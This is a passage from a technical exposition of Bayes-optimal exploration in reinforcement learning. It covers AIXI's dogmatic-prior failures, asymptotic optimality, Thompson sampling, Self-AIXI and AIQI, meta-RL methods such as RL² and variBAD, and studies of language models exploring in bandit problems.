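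No policy is self-optimising over these two environments. A policy that chooses the left door with probability q earns q in L and 1 − q in R, so in one of them it falls at least 1/2 short of the optimal value, however long the horizon. Short programs can compute both environments, so AIXI's class contains them, along with many others in which an early choice is irreversible. Hutter's theorem gives no guarantee for this class because it requires that a self-optimising policy exist.

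One response is to measure the agent's shortfall only against the best it could still do from its present situation. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if this shortfall disappears over time in every environment. The strong version requires the shortfall itself to approach zero, and the weak version requires only its average over time to do so. The two doors pose no problem under this standard, because after choosing the wrong one, the agent earns 0, which is the best it can still get.

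AIXI fails even the weak version. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter attribute this to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future reward has to start collecting reward early, so it relies on its initial belief to decide what is worth trying and may never see the evidence that would correct that belief.

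### A belief that rules out exploring

Leike and Hutter showed how extreme this can be. Suppose, for example, that an agent has two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 0.5 at each step. Button B gives a reward of 1 at each step in the safe environment, but in the dangerous environment, pressing it even once leads to a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does next.

An agent that gives the dangerous environment a weight of 0.99 expects 0.5 from always pressing A and 0.01 from pressing B, so it presses A. Because A gives the same reward in both environments, the agent's belief never changes and it never presses B. It would try B only if it thought the safe environment was more likely than not. When the agent can return to the known option after one bad result, the probability needed is much lower. With a discount factor of 0.99 it is 1/101, so a probability of 0.01 is just enough.

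Leike and Hutter's construction works for any computable policy π. They start with an ordinary mixture M that gives every computable environment some weight. They then define an environment D that behaves exactly like M as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, D pays 0 forever. The new mixture is

½ D + (ε/2) M,

where ε is any small positive number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, because M does.

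While the agent follows π, D and M predict its observations equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights at 1/(1 + ε) for D and ε/(1 + ε) for M. Following π has the same expected value under both. Deviating is worth 0 under D and at most 1 under M, so its overall expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore follows π as long as π's expected value is greater than ε. With ε = 0.01, it deviates only if that value falls to 1 per cent of the maximum or less.

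Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while guessing at random would get half. An agent that cares only about the next reward deviates from π whenever π's next prediction looks almost certain to be wrong, because it gives up almost no expected reward by doing so.

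The dogmatic agent is still maximising its objective. Under its belief, π is the best policy, and any deviation would be disastrous in environment D. As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, so the agent remains wrong only about actions it never takes.

### How unusual the bad beliefs are

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and a dogmatic prior amounts to an unusual choice of language. For pure prediction, the choice hardly matters in the long run, because Solomonoff's method makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of bits, and a change of language adds at most a constant to that limit. Leike and Hutter proved that no similar result holds for AIXI. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it predicted, an agent may never see what another action would have brought.

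The change of language can be small. With ε = 0.01, a program written in the ordinary language needs at most 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. The damage comes from the short program for D, which gives a complicated environment a very large weight.

In another of their constructions, AIXI has a lifetime of m steps, and the programming language requires every program to begin with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. All scrambling patterns have equal weight, so on average the observations do not depend on what the agent does, and every policy is optimal. The language is contrived, because every program must have at least as many bits as the agent's lifetime has steps.

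A defender of AIXI can reply that a sensible designer would choose neither language. Leike and Hutter agree that both are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory test of naturalness. Requiring short translations to and from a reference language only moves the problem to the choice of reference language. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another and found that the ranking he was looking for does not exist.

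The defence therefore depends on judging which beliefs are reasonable, which a universal belief was supposed to make unnecessary. The defence works better for smaller classes of environments. In ergodic Markov decision processes, no action causes permanent loss, so this class does not include D. If the agent's planning horizon also grows over time, the Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense for any positive weights.

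The 2025 paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single agents because its class of environments is so general. The paper also acknowledges that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally. Both claims are defensible, since a larger class reduces the risk of leaving out the true environment but also contains more threats that the agent can never safely test.

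### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal whatever weights it uses, but this doesn't distinguish it from any other policy.

Every policy π, however bad, is Pareto optimal in the class of computable environments, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some. If a rival does better than π in some environment, the two policies must choose different actions after some shared history. Another environment reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. A program can compute this environment, so it belongs to the class. The rival does worse than π there, so it is not at least as good as π in every environment.

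The same kind of environment makes the Legg–Hutter score depend on the weights. Suppose an environment with weight 0.999 gives permanent reward or permanent loss depending on the first action. A policy then scores more than 0.999 if its first action is right and less than 0.001 if it is wrong, however capable the policy is afterwards. If AIXI's first action is the one that leads to permanent loss, AIXI scores close to zero. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, comes close to the highest score under some universal prior.

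The table shows how AIXI performs by each standard when the class contains every computable environment.

| Standard | Requirement | Does AIXI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimality | highest average value under its own belief | yes, by definition |
| Pareto optimality | no policy at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | yes, but so does every policy |
| Self-optimisation | average reward approaches the informed optimum everywhere | no, and no policy can |
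| Strong asymptotic optimality | shortfall from the best still possible approaches zero everywhere | no, and no deterministic policy can |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | average of that shortfall over time approaches zero everywhere | no, but some policies that explore more do |

### Making the agent explore

If an agent explores too little, a designer can add exploration, for example by using Thompson sampling. In 2016, Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in general environments, meaning that its expected shortfall approaches zero.

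In the two-button example, suppose the agent draws a new environment at each step. With probability 0.01 it draws the safe environment and presses B. Pressing A never changes the belief, so this probability stays the same until the agent presses B, which it has about a 99 per cent chance of doing within 500 steps. It then discovers the better button if the environment is safe, but loses all future rewards if the environment is dangerous. The guarantee holds in both cases, because after the disaster no policy can earn more than 0.

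With a discount factor of 0.99, Thompson sampling has a value of about 0.25 under this belief, half the Bayes-optimal value of 0.5. A designer who shares the belief has no reason to accept this loss. Someone who thinks the belief is far too pessimistic may prefer Thompson sampling, but changing the belief would address the problem more directly.

Lattimore's *BayesExp* follows the Bayes-optimal policy most of the time and adds periods of exploration. It is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever programming language defines the weights. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also note that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by walking into a trap, where the best remaining policy is easy to find because no action helps.

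*Inq*, a randomised agent that makes planned expeditions to gather information, achieves even the strong version. However, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) cite a proof that agents meeting such standards are certain to die. To rule out every mistaken belief, an agent must keep testing actions that look fatal, and eventually one of them kills it. Despite the problems with Bayes-optimality, they regard it as the best criterion currently available.

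The right amount of exploration therefore depends on whether mistakes can be undone. A patient shop owner can keep testing prices at little cost. When a single action can cause a permanent disaster, asymptotic optimality is a poor goal because an agent can meet it without avoiding the disaster.

### Choosing the belief for the worst case

In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening and colleagues instead look for the belief at which the Bayes-optimal value is lowest, and for a policy that does well against it. They found that these policies were more robust than policies based on a uniform belief, although the worst-case belief depended on the problem.

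If an agent choosing between two doors assigns probability p to environment L, the Bayes-optimal value is the larger of p and 1 − p. This value is lowest at p = 1/2, where every policy is Bayes-optimal. Only choosing each door with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected value of 1/2 in both environments. An agent with a fixed belief never needs to randomise, but randomising here protects it if that belief is wrong.

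A drawback of the worst-case approach is that, with the two buttons, the agent never tries B, because always pressing A guarantees 0.5 in both environments and no policy can guarantee more. The dogmatic agent also never tries B, but for a different reason.

A designer can instead aim for the lowest worst-case regret. Suppose the agent presses B at the first step with probability q and otherwise stays with A. Its regret is 0.5(1 − q) in the safe environment and 0.5q in the dangerous one. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 1/2, where both are 0.25. This agent does explore, but it has a 50 per cent chance of disaster if B is dangerous.

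Neither version helps much when the class contains every computable environment. For worst-case value, the most pessimistic belief puts all its weight on an environment that always gives a reward of 0, where every policy is equally good. For worst-case regret, the difficulty comes from environments with a secret sequence of actions, which give a reward of 1 for each correct action and 0 forever after the first mistake. With two actions and a long sequence, an agent that doesn't know the secret can do no better than guess. At a discount factor of 0.99, every policy has some such environment in which it gets only about 1 per cent of the informed optimum. A worst-case belief is useful only after the designer has ruled out most environments, which again requires judging which are plausible.

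### Learning to predict one's own actions

AIXI's difficulties with exploration come from its belief, and its enormous search is a separate problem. At each step, AIXI runs the full recursion over every sequence of future actions and observations, then discards most of the work. Game-playing systems such as MuZero avoid some of this repetition by training a network to predict the actions their search would choose.

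Catt and colleagues took this idea to its theoretical limit with *Self-AIXI*. Besides its belief about the environment, Self-AIXI has a belief about its own policy. It treats its past actions as data, and each policy gains weight by predicting them well. After history h, it gives action a the score

Σ ω(π | h) Σ ξ(μ | h) Q(π, μ, h, a),

where ω(π | h) is the current weight of policy π, and Q(π, μ, h, a) is the expected discounted reward in environment μ if the agent takes a now and follows π afterwards. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest score. It therefore maximises only over the present action and predicts its later actions instead of planning them.

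Suppose that, in the ten-round example with a known option and an untested one, the agent gives a weight of 0.05 to a policy that stays with the known option unless it learns that the untested one is good, and 0.95 to a policy that chooses at random in every round. The known option then scores 4.573 and the untested one 4.563. The agent takes the known option because it predicts that it will probably ignore what it learns, which gives the information little value.

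The first policy was certain to take the known option, so taking it raises that policy's weight to 0.095. In the second round the untested option scores 4.19 and the known one 4.14, so the agent tries the untested option. Its expected total is 6.5, compared with the Bayes-optimal 6.7, because it tries the untested option one round late. It had to learn about its own behavior before it could value learning about that option.

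Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI's value approaches zero under certain conditions, including that the agent's own policy is among those it considers possible. If the proof is right, learning to predict one's own improvements can replace the search, at least in the limit. The result does not bound how long this takes. Because it only compares Self-AIXI with AIXI, a dogmatic prior could still lead both agents to the same bad policy. Self-AIXI is also no more computable than AIXI.

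They also compared practical approximations of the two agents, which use a much smaller class of environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three of the five test environments and equally well in the other two.

### A gap in the proof

The proof also requires the policy to be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the shortfall that would follow the worst possible next action must not be much larger than the shortfall on the path the agent takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can be at most about 1 per cent larger in expectation. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases. The condition is demanding because an agent's predictions can be accurate along its own path and poor elsewhere.

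*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls the assumptions behind Self-AIXI's convergence to AIXI unjustified, citing a 2025 criticism by Cole Wyeth. The criticism also affects work such as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), which takes that convergence as established.

Kim and Lee repair the result by making Self-AIXI choose a random action with a small probability τ at each step. Every action then has some chance of being taken, so the agent's predictions become accurate for short departures from its usual behavior as well as for that behavior itself. They prove that, for any chosen ε, if τ is small enough, the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best still possible.

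The repair brings back the danger of forced exploration. For a similar agent, Kim and Lee's conditions with ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99 require τ to be at most 0.0001. If one of two buttons is always fatal, an agent with τ = 0.0001 has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of pressing it by accident at each step, and a less than 1 per cent chance of surviving 100,000 steps. Its guarantee still holds because, at any given moment, the danger within its effective horizon is small.

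### Learning without a model of the environment

*AIQI* is a similar agent, which Kim and Lee describe as the first universal agent without a model of the environment. AIXI and Self-AIXI predict observations and rewards, then use those predictions to derive the value of an action. AIQI directly predicts the total reward after each action, using a mixture of many predictors. It takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally chooses at random.

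The agent can check such a prediction only after receiving all the rewards it covers, which takes 917 steps with ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. Kim and Lee therefore insert the observed totals into the history at widely spaced points, so that each total is complete before the agent needs it for its next prediction.

In every environment of the class, AIQI's shortfall from the best value still possible provably stays below ε eventually, and so does its shortfall from the Bayes-optimal value. An agent can therefore come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in the long run without planning and without predicting its observations. The result does not cover AIQI's early decisions, which matter most under discounting and which it makes while knowing little about the value of any action. A Bayes-optimal agent takes into account what it will learn from even its first action.

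AIQI also lacks one of AIXI's strengths. When another policy has chosen all the actions so far, AIXI can learn to act optimally from that history if any policy could. AIQI may instead learn how much reward follows each action under the other policy, and then choose badly when it takes over.

Kim and Lee's proofs assume a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the correct one. This assumption is circular for AIQI, because its future rewards depend on its policy, which depends on its predictions of those rewards. A hypothetical device called a *reflective oracle* can resolve this circularity. It answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle, and it answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself.

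Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) apply such oracles to Self-AIXI in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They suggest that people plan similarly, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following. "Limit-computable" means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although in general nobody can tell when it has.

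## Neural networks trained across many tasks

An engineer can approach the Bayes-optimal value by training a neural network with memory on many related tasks, without writing down a belief or running a search. The network starts each task with no label identifying it, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise its total reward. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes such methods as learning to reinforcement learn. The training is slow and needs a lot of data, but the resulting agent learns quickly in each new task.

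### The task distribution as the prior

Suppose the engineer draws tasks from a distribution p, so that environment μ comes up with probability p(μ). A network with weights θ acts as a policy π_θ, which turns the history within the current task into an action. Its expected total reward over all tasks is

J(θ) = Σ p(μ) V(π_θ, μ) = V(π_θ, p) ≤ V*(p).

The sum is a policy's value under the belief p. Training to maximise J therefore searches for the Bayes-optimal policy under the prior p, and no network can achieve more than V*(p) on average. The engineer can do this without a formula for p, as long as they can sample tasks from it.

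In the ten-round problem with a known option and an untested one, the engineer would make the untested option good in 40 per cent of the training tasks. The highest achievable expected total reward is then 6.7. The engineer doesn't give the network the 40 per cent figure, but the training tasks reflect it.

Training does not require programming Bayes' rule, for the same reason that BAMCP needs no belief updates inside its search tree. Among the training tasks that share a history, each environment appears in proportion to its probability under the updated belief. Training therefore favours the actions with the highest expected reward under that belief.

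A network reaches the Bayes-optimal value only if it keeps its memory throughout a task. In the ten-round problem, a network that retains nothing from earlier rounds can't do better than 5, the value of always taking the known option. *RL²*, a method that two groups proposed in 2016, feeds each action and reward back into a recurrent network. It clears the network's memory only when a new task begins, even if the agent returns to its starting position several times during a task.

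Training must also count every reward from the first step, and the network must be large enough to represent the optimal policy. Finally, training has to succeed, which is hard to verify because reward can stop rising at V*(p) or well below it, and in most problems nobody can compute V*(p). If the engineer reuses a fixed set of training tasks, that set becomes the effective prior, and the network may do worse on new tasks from the distribution the set was drawn from.

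### Which rewards count

Beck and colleagues divide an agent's time in one task into H episodes, and their training objective counts only the reward after the first K. Setting K = 0 gives the objective above. With a larger K, the agent can explore during the first K episodes without reducing the reward that counts, so a different policy is optimal.

In the ten-round problem, suppose the untested option is good in only 1 per cent of tasks. If every round counts, trying it lowers the expected total from 5 to 4.555, so the agent should not try it. If the first round does not count, trying it raises the expected total from 4.5 to 4.545. A network trained on tasks where the first round does not count should therefore try the option, however unlikely it is to be good. If someone then uses that network on tasks where the first round counts, it loses 0.445 per task on average.

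A network trained with free episodes is still Bayes-optimal, but for a utility function that gives the rewards in those episodes no weight. Beck and colleagues use the example of a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. With free episodes, it should search every drawer and cupboard before it starts cooking. Without them, it should look for utensils while the water boils, and perhaps make do with a worse pan. Free episodes also encourage risks, because breaking something during them doesn't reduce the agent's utility. Those risks may be acceptable in a laboratory but not in a customer's home.

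*MAML*, a well-known alternative to RL², usually leaves the reward from the first episodes out of its training objective. In the simplest version, the agent plays one episode with its initial weights, adjusts the weights to raise its reward, and plays again. Training chooses initial weights that lead to high reward after this adjustment. The agent can't learn during the first episode, so the robot might touch a hot stove several times before it learns not to, whereas a network with memory could stop after one touch. However, MAML can keep improving on a task unlike any in its training, because it learns there by ordinary reinforcement learning.

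### Learning an explicit belief

In RL², the network keeps whatever it infers about the task in its memory, with no separate representation of the agent's belief. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) instead trains one part of the agent to represent the belief and another to act on it.

The encoder, a recurrent network, takes the history as input and outputs a mean and a variance for each of a few numbers that describe the task, five in the experiments. These define a probability distribution that represents the agent's belief about the task, including its uncertainty. During training, a decoder samples values from this distribution and uses them to predict the rewards, and in general also the movements, over the whole task, including steps the agent has not yet taken. It can predict those steps only if the encoder has extracted the relevant information from the history. A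 penalty on large changes between successive beliefs makes the previous belief act as a prior.

The policy receives the current state, the means and the variances, so it can search when the variances are large and head for the goal when they are small. A Thompson-sampling agent, by contrast, always acts as if it were certain.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, which was equally likely to be in any cell not close to the agent's starting corner. The agent lost 0.1 for each step away from the goal and earned 1 for each step on it. Every 15 steps, the agent returned to the corner and the goal stayed in place. Training maximised total reward over four of these 15-step episodes, or 60 steps.

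The grid is small enough to program the Bayes-optimal policy by hand. From the second episode onwards, that policy did as well as an agent that knew the goal's position. VariBAD matched that agent from the third episode, and Thompson sampling needed six episodes. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the grid systematically, whereas Thompson sampling picks a possible goal, walks straight to it, and picks another if the first was wrong, so it keeps crossing cells it has already searched.

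Only 4 of 20 variBAD training runs found the exact Bayes-optimal policy, and none of the RL² runs did, although the policies from both methods came very close to the optimal reward. In most runs, the cells still unsearched at the start of the second episode did not all lie on a single shortest path from the corner, so the agent had to take a detour to check them. The exact optimum requires planning the first search with the second in mind, and small mistakes in this planning reduce reward so little that training provides little signal to correct them.

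Further tests with simulated walking and running robots compared the methods with an agent that had been told the task. In one test, the robot had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. Only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and variBAD came close to the informed agent. The informed agent was not quite optimal, because PEARL, a method similar to Thompson sampling, slightly outscored it, so variBAD may have had more room for improvement than this comparison suggests. PEARL only began to do well in the third episode, but it needed far less training data.

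### Comparison with exact Bayes-optimal agents

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained networks behave Bayes-optimally on 14 small problems. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation from a source with unknown parameters, such as a biased coin. In the other four, it chose between two options with unknown average rewards. Each task lasted 20 steps. They trained ten recurrent networks for each problem and compared them with Bayesian predictors on the prediction problems and with an agent that followed the Gittins index on the choice problems.

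The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the benchmarks. The ten training runs for each problem started out differently but converged on nearly the same behaviour. The networks also handled tasks of 30 steps, although they had been trained on only 20. Networks without recurrent memory, which saw only the last few steps, did much worse. Extending their window to cover the whole task almost closed the gap on some problems, but on others performance levelled off below the recurrent network's.

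The prediction results are more exact because the Bayesian predictors are optimal for those problems. However, a prediction doesn't affect the network's next input, so these problems test whether it keeps track of evidence but not whether it explores. The choice problems do test exploration, but their benchmark is slightly off because the Gittins index is optimal for a process that never ends. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, 36 per cent of the weight of such a process lies beyond step 20, so an agent following the index explores a little too much near the end. The comparison also used average rewards, which could hide differences in choices that barely affect reward. The results are therefore evidence of near-optimal exploration in these problems, but not of an exact match.

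Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. For a coin with an unknown bias, a Bayesian predictor needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails. To test whether a trained network stores the same information, the researchers fed identical histories to the network and the Bayesian predictor, and trained a second, small network to translate the internal state of one into that of the other. They then checked whether the translated state produced the same output.

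Translating the trained network's states into the Bayesian agent's worked very well. Translating in the other direction often gave states that produced noticeably different outputs. The researchers attribute this to the networks storing more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the Bayesian agent is in the same state after both, but a network may be in a different state after each, and no translator can recover both states from the same counts.

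A successful translation of states is weak evidence by itself, because in the choice problems the states of untrained networks could often be translated about as well as those of trained ones. A large recurrent network with random weights already ends up in a different state for each history, and a translator can work out the counts from that state. The match between outputs after training is stronger evidence, since an untrained network has the information but doesn't use it properly.

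### Why training may never discover useful information

The formula for J gives the best possible result of training, but training may not reach it. Suppose a prize of 1 is behind one of two doors, and the agent can read a sign that shows which door, though reading it reduces the reward by 0.1. The best policy is to read the sign and follow it, which earns 0.9. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. An untrained network can't yet use the sign to choose the right door, so it averages 0.5 without reading it and only 0.4 after reading it.

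Let s be the probability that the network reads the sign and f the probability that it then picks the right door. Its expected reward is

0.5 + s(f − 0.6).

Reading the sign raises expected reward only if f is above 0.6. Below that, training reduces s. But f improves only through practice, which the network gets only when it reads the sign. If each probability changes at a rate equal to its effect on expected reward, and f starts at 0.5, training succeeds only if s starts above 0.1. If the network has to choose the right one of four actions three times in a row to reach the sign, an untrained network gets there only about 1.6 per cent of the time, so it would learn to ignore the sign.

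Beck and colleagues describe the same problem for the robot cook, which learns to cook only after it has found the ingredients, and has a reason to look for them only if it can cook. One remedy is a temporary bonus of more than 0.1 for reading the sign, which makes reading worthwhile from the start, so the network learns what the sign means. The engineer can then remove the bonus, because otherwise the network might keep reading signs even when doing so lowers its reward on the task itself.

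*HyperX* applies this idea to variBAD. It adds a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of state and belief and another for situations that the decoder still predicts badly. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training, so that the final policy maximises the true reward.

Ambrogioni reshapes the reward in a way that never changes which policy is best. His method computes C, the amount the agent would earn if it drew one environment from its current belief and acted on that draw from then on. In this example, C is 0.5 before the agent reads the sign and 1 afterwards. The reshaped reward for an action is the true reward plus the change in C, ignoring discounting.

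| Action | True reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sign | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Open the right door after reading | 1 | 0 |
| Open the wrong door after reading | 0 | −1 |
| Guess correctly without reading | 1 | +0.5 |
| Guess wrongly without reading | 0 | −0.5 |

With the reshaped rewards, reading the sign is rewarded immediately. Reshaping subtracts 0.5 from the total for every sequence of actions, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. For the same reason, it does not help a network that does not yet use what the sign says. Such a network's true total averages −0.1 if it reads the sign and then chooses at random, compared with 0 if it guesses without reading. Ambrogioni's agent avoids this problem because it also starts with the best policy for each known environment, so it can use the information immediately. That requires an engineer who can solve each environment separately.

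*DREAM* separates the two skills in another way. It identifies which facts about a task are useful to an agent that knows the task, then trains a second policy to discover those facts. According to Beck and colleagues, it needs a description of each training task and may not be optimal if the free episodes are too short to discover everything.

### Towards general agents

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace the development from MAML and RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large network with memory, trained on a very wide range of tasks. Its training relied on an automatic curriculum, which selects suitable tasks as the agent improves, and on distillation, in which one network learns to copy another. Beck and colleagues regard the agent as proof that a network can learn complicated exploration from total reward alone, but they note that this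 took many samples. They also suspect that useful exploration was not especially hard to discover in its tasks.

Hoppmann and Scholz complain that researchers rarely define their performance measures mathematically, which makes methods hard to compare. They see a related problem with large general-purpose models, which increasingly show abilities that used to come from special training. Without precise measures, it is hard to say how far such a model has learned to learn. The Bayes-optimal value would be a natural measure for exploration, but computing it requires an explicit task distribution and a problem small enough to solve.

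### Language models in bandit problems

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tests language models on bandit problems. The prompt contains a description of the problem and all earlier choices and rewards, and the model chooses the next option. The model's weights do not change, so the prompt is its only memory of the task. Its original training on text does not guarantee Bayes-optimal choices, because that training rewards predicting text rather than earning reward in bandit problems.

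Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each problem lasted 50 steps and had 5, 10 or 20 options, which some prompts presented as coloured buttons. When the models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, the smallest tried 40 per cent of 10 buttons, averaged over 64 problems, and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25 per cent. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45 per cent. The models rarely tried anything new after the first ten steps, and mostly repeated the best option they had found.

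When the researchers filled the prompt with repetitions of one choice, the smallest model made that choice 96 per cent of the time, whatever the reward, compared with 14 per cent for the largest model. The models also often failed to act on their own reasoning, which was correct in 87 per cent of cases. Even when it was correct, 64 per cent of their choices went to the option with the best record.

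Schmied and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning on bandit problems and on noughts and crosses. The models explored more and acted on their reasoning more often, but their exploration was still suboptimal. The training resembles RL² in that it credits each choice with all the reward that follows, so a model can learn that trying a new button can lead to more reward later. But it also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so the best policy under this objective may not reach the Bayes-optimal value, even if training succeeds completely.

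The study measured regret and compared the models with random choice and the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which it treated as the upper limit on performance. UCB is not Bayes-optimal, and in the simulated clinical trial it produced fewer successes than the Gittins rule, so a language model that matched UCB could still be well short of the optimum. But the Bayes-optimal policy for the test tasks earns at least as much on average as UCB, so a model that earns less than UCB falls short of the Bayes-optimal value by at least the difference.

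A Bayes-optimal agent can leave many options untried. With a uniform belief about each success rate and 40 rounds left, an untested option is worth trying only if the best known one succeeds less than about 81 per cent of the time. Nearly one option in five is better than that, so an optimal agent with 20 such options would often settle on one before it had tried half of them. The test problems did not draw their options from a uniform distribution, so the 81 per cent figure does not apply to them directly. But because leaving options untried can be optimal, the high regret is better evidence of poor exploration than the share of buttons tried.

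It is also unclear how much of the shortfall comes from poor planning. A prompt containing only "maximise your reward" does not specify how good the options are likely to be. A model may explore too little because it plans badly or because it underestimates how much the options differ. A study could separate these causes by stating in the prompt the distribution from which the options are drawn, then comparing the model's performance with the Bayes-optimal value for that distribution.

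*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) examined exploration and exploitation separately. Language models could pick the best option from past results in small problems, but did worse in moderately sized ones. Reasoning models did better than other models of the same size from the same provider, though they were often slow or expensive. The models were more useful for exploration when there were too many possible actions to list. A language model can suggest a few promising actions, and an ordinary bandit algorithm can then choose among them. In the study's text-based problems, this worked far better than a method without a language model.

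According to the same study, language models do better when the prompt summarises the results so far. For a bandit problem, such a summary can contain all the information in the belief state, so part of the difficulty seems to be extracting that information from a long list of results. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemma 2 was small even then, so the figures are not reliable estimates for the leading systems of 2026.

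### Tasks outside the training distribution

A network that matches the Bayes-optimal agent on its training distribution may fail elsewhere. One possible reason is that its prior is wrong for the new tasks. A network trained on ten-round tasks in which the untested option is good 40 per cent of the time will try that option first. If only 5 per cent of untested options are good in a new setting, trying them first lowers the expected reward by 0.225 per task. An exact Bayesian agent with the same prior would make the same mistake.

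A trained network can also encounter a history that never occurred in training. Suppose the untested option pays 1 in the first round and 0 in the second, which is impossible in every training task. This history has probability zero under p, so the network's next actions don't affect J. Two networks can therefore both attain V*(p) but respond differently to this history, and no test on the training distribution can distinguish them. Bayes' rule doesn't define a posterior here either, because it would divide by zero. A designer who writes down an explicit belief can at least see which possibilities it excludes and add them.

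Zintgraf and colleagues expect variBAD to have two problems on unfamiliar tasks, since the encoder may infer the wrong belief and the policy may act poorly on a belief it has never encountered. Performance can also drop when a task runs longer than in training. On the grid, RL² earned less after the fourth episode, where its training had ended, although Mikulik and colleagues' networks continued to work when tasks ran for 30 steps instead of 20. Beck and colleagues report that methods like RL² often perform poorly outside the training distribution, and doubt that a robot cook trained this way would learn to use a stove if it had never seen one.
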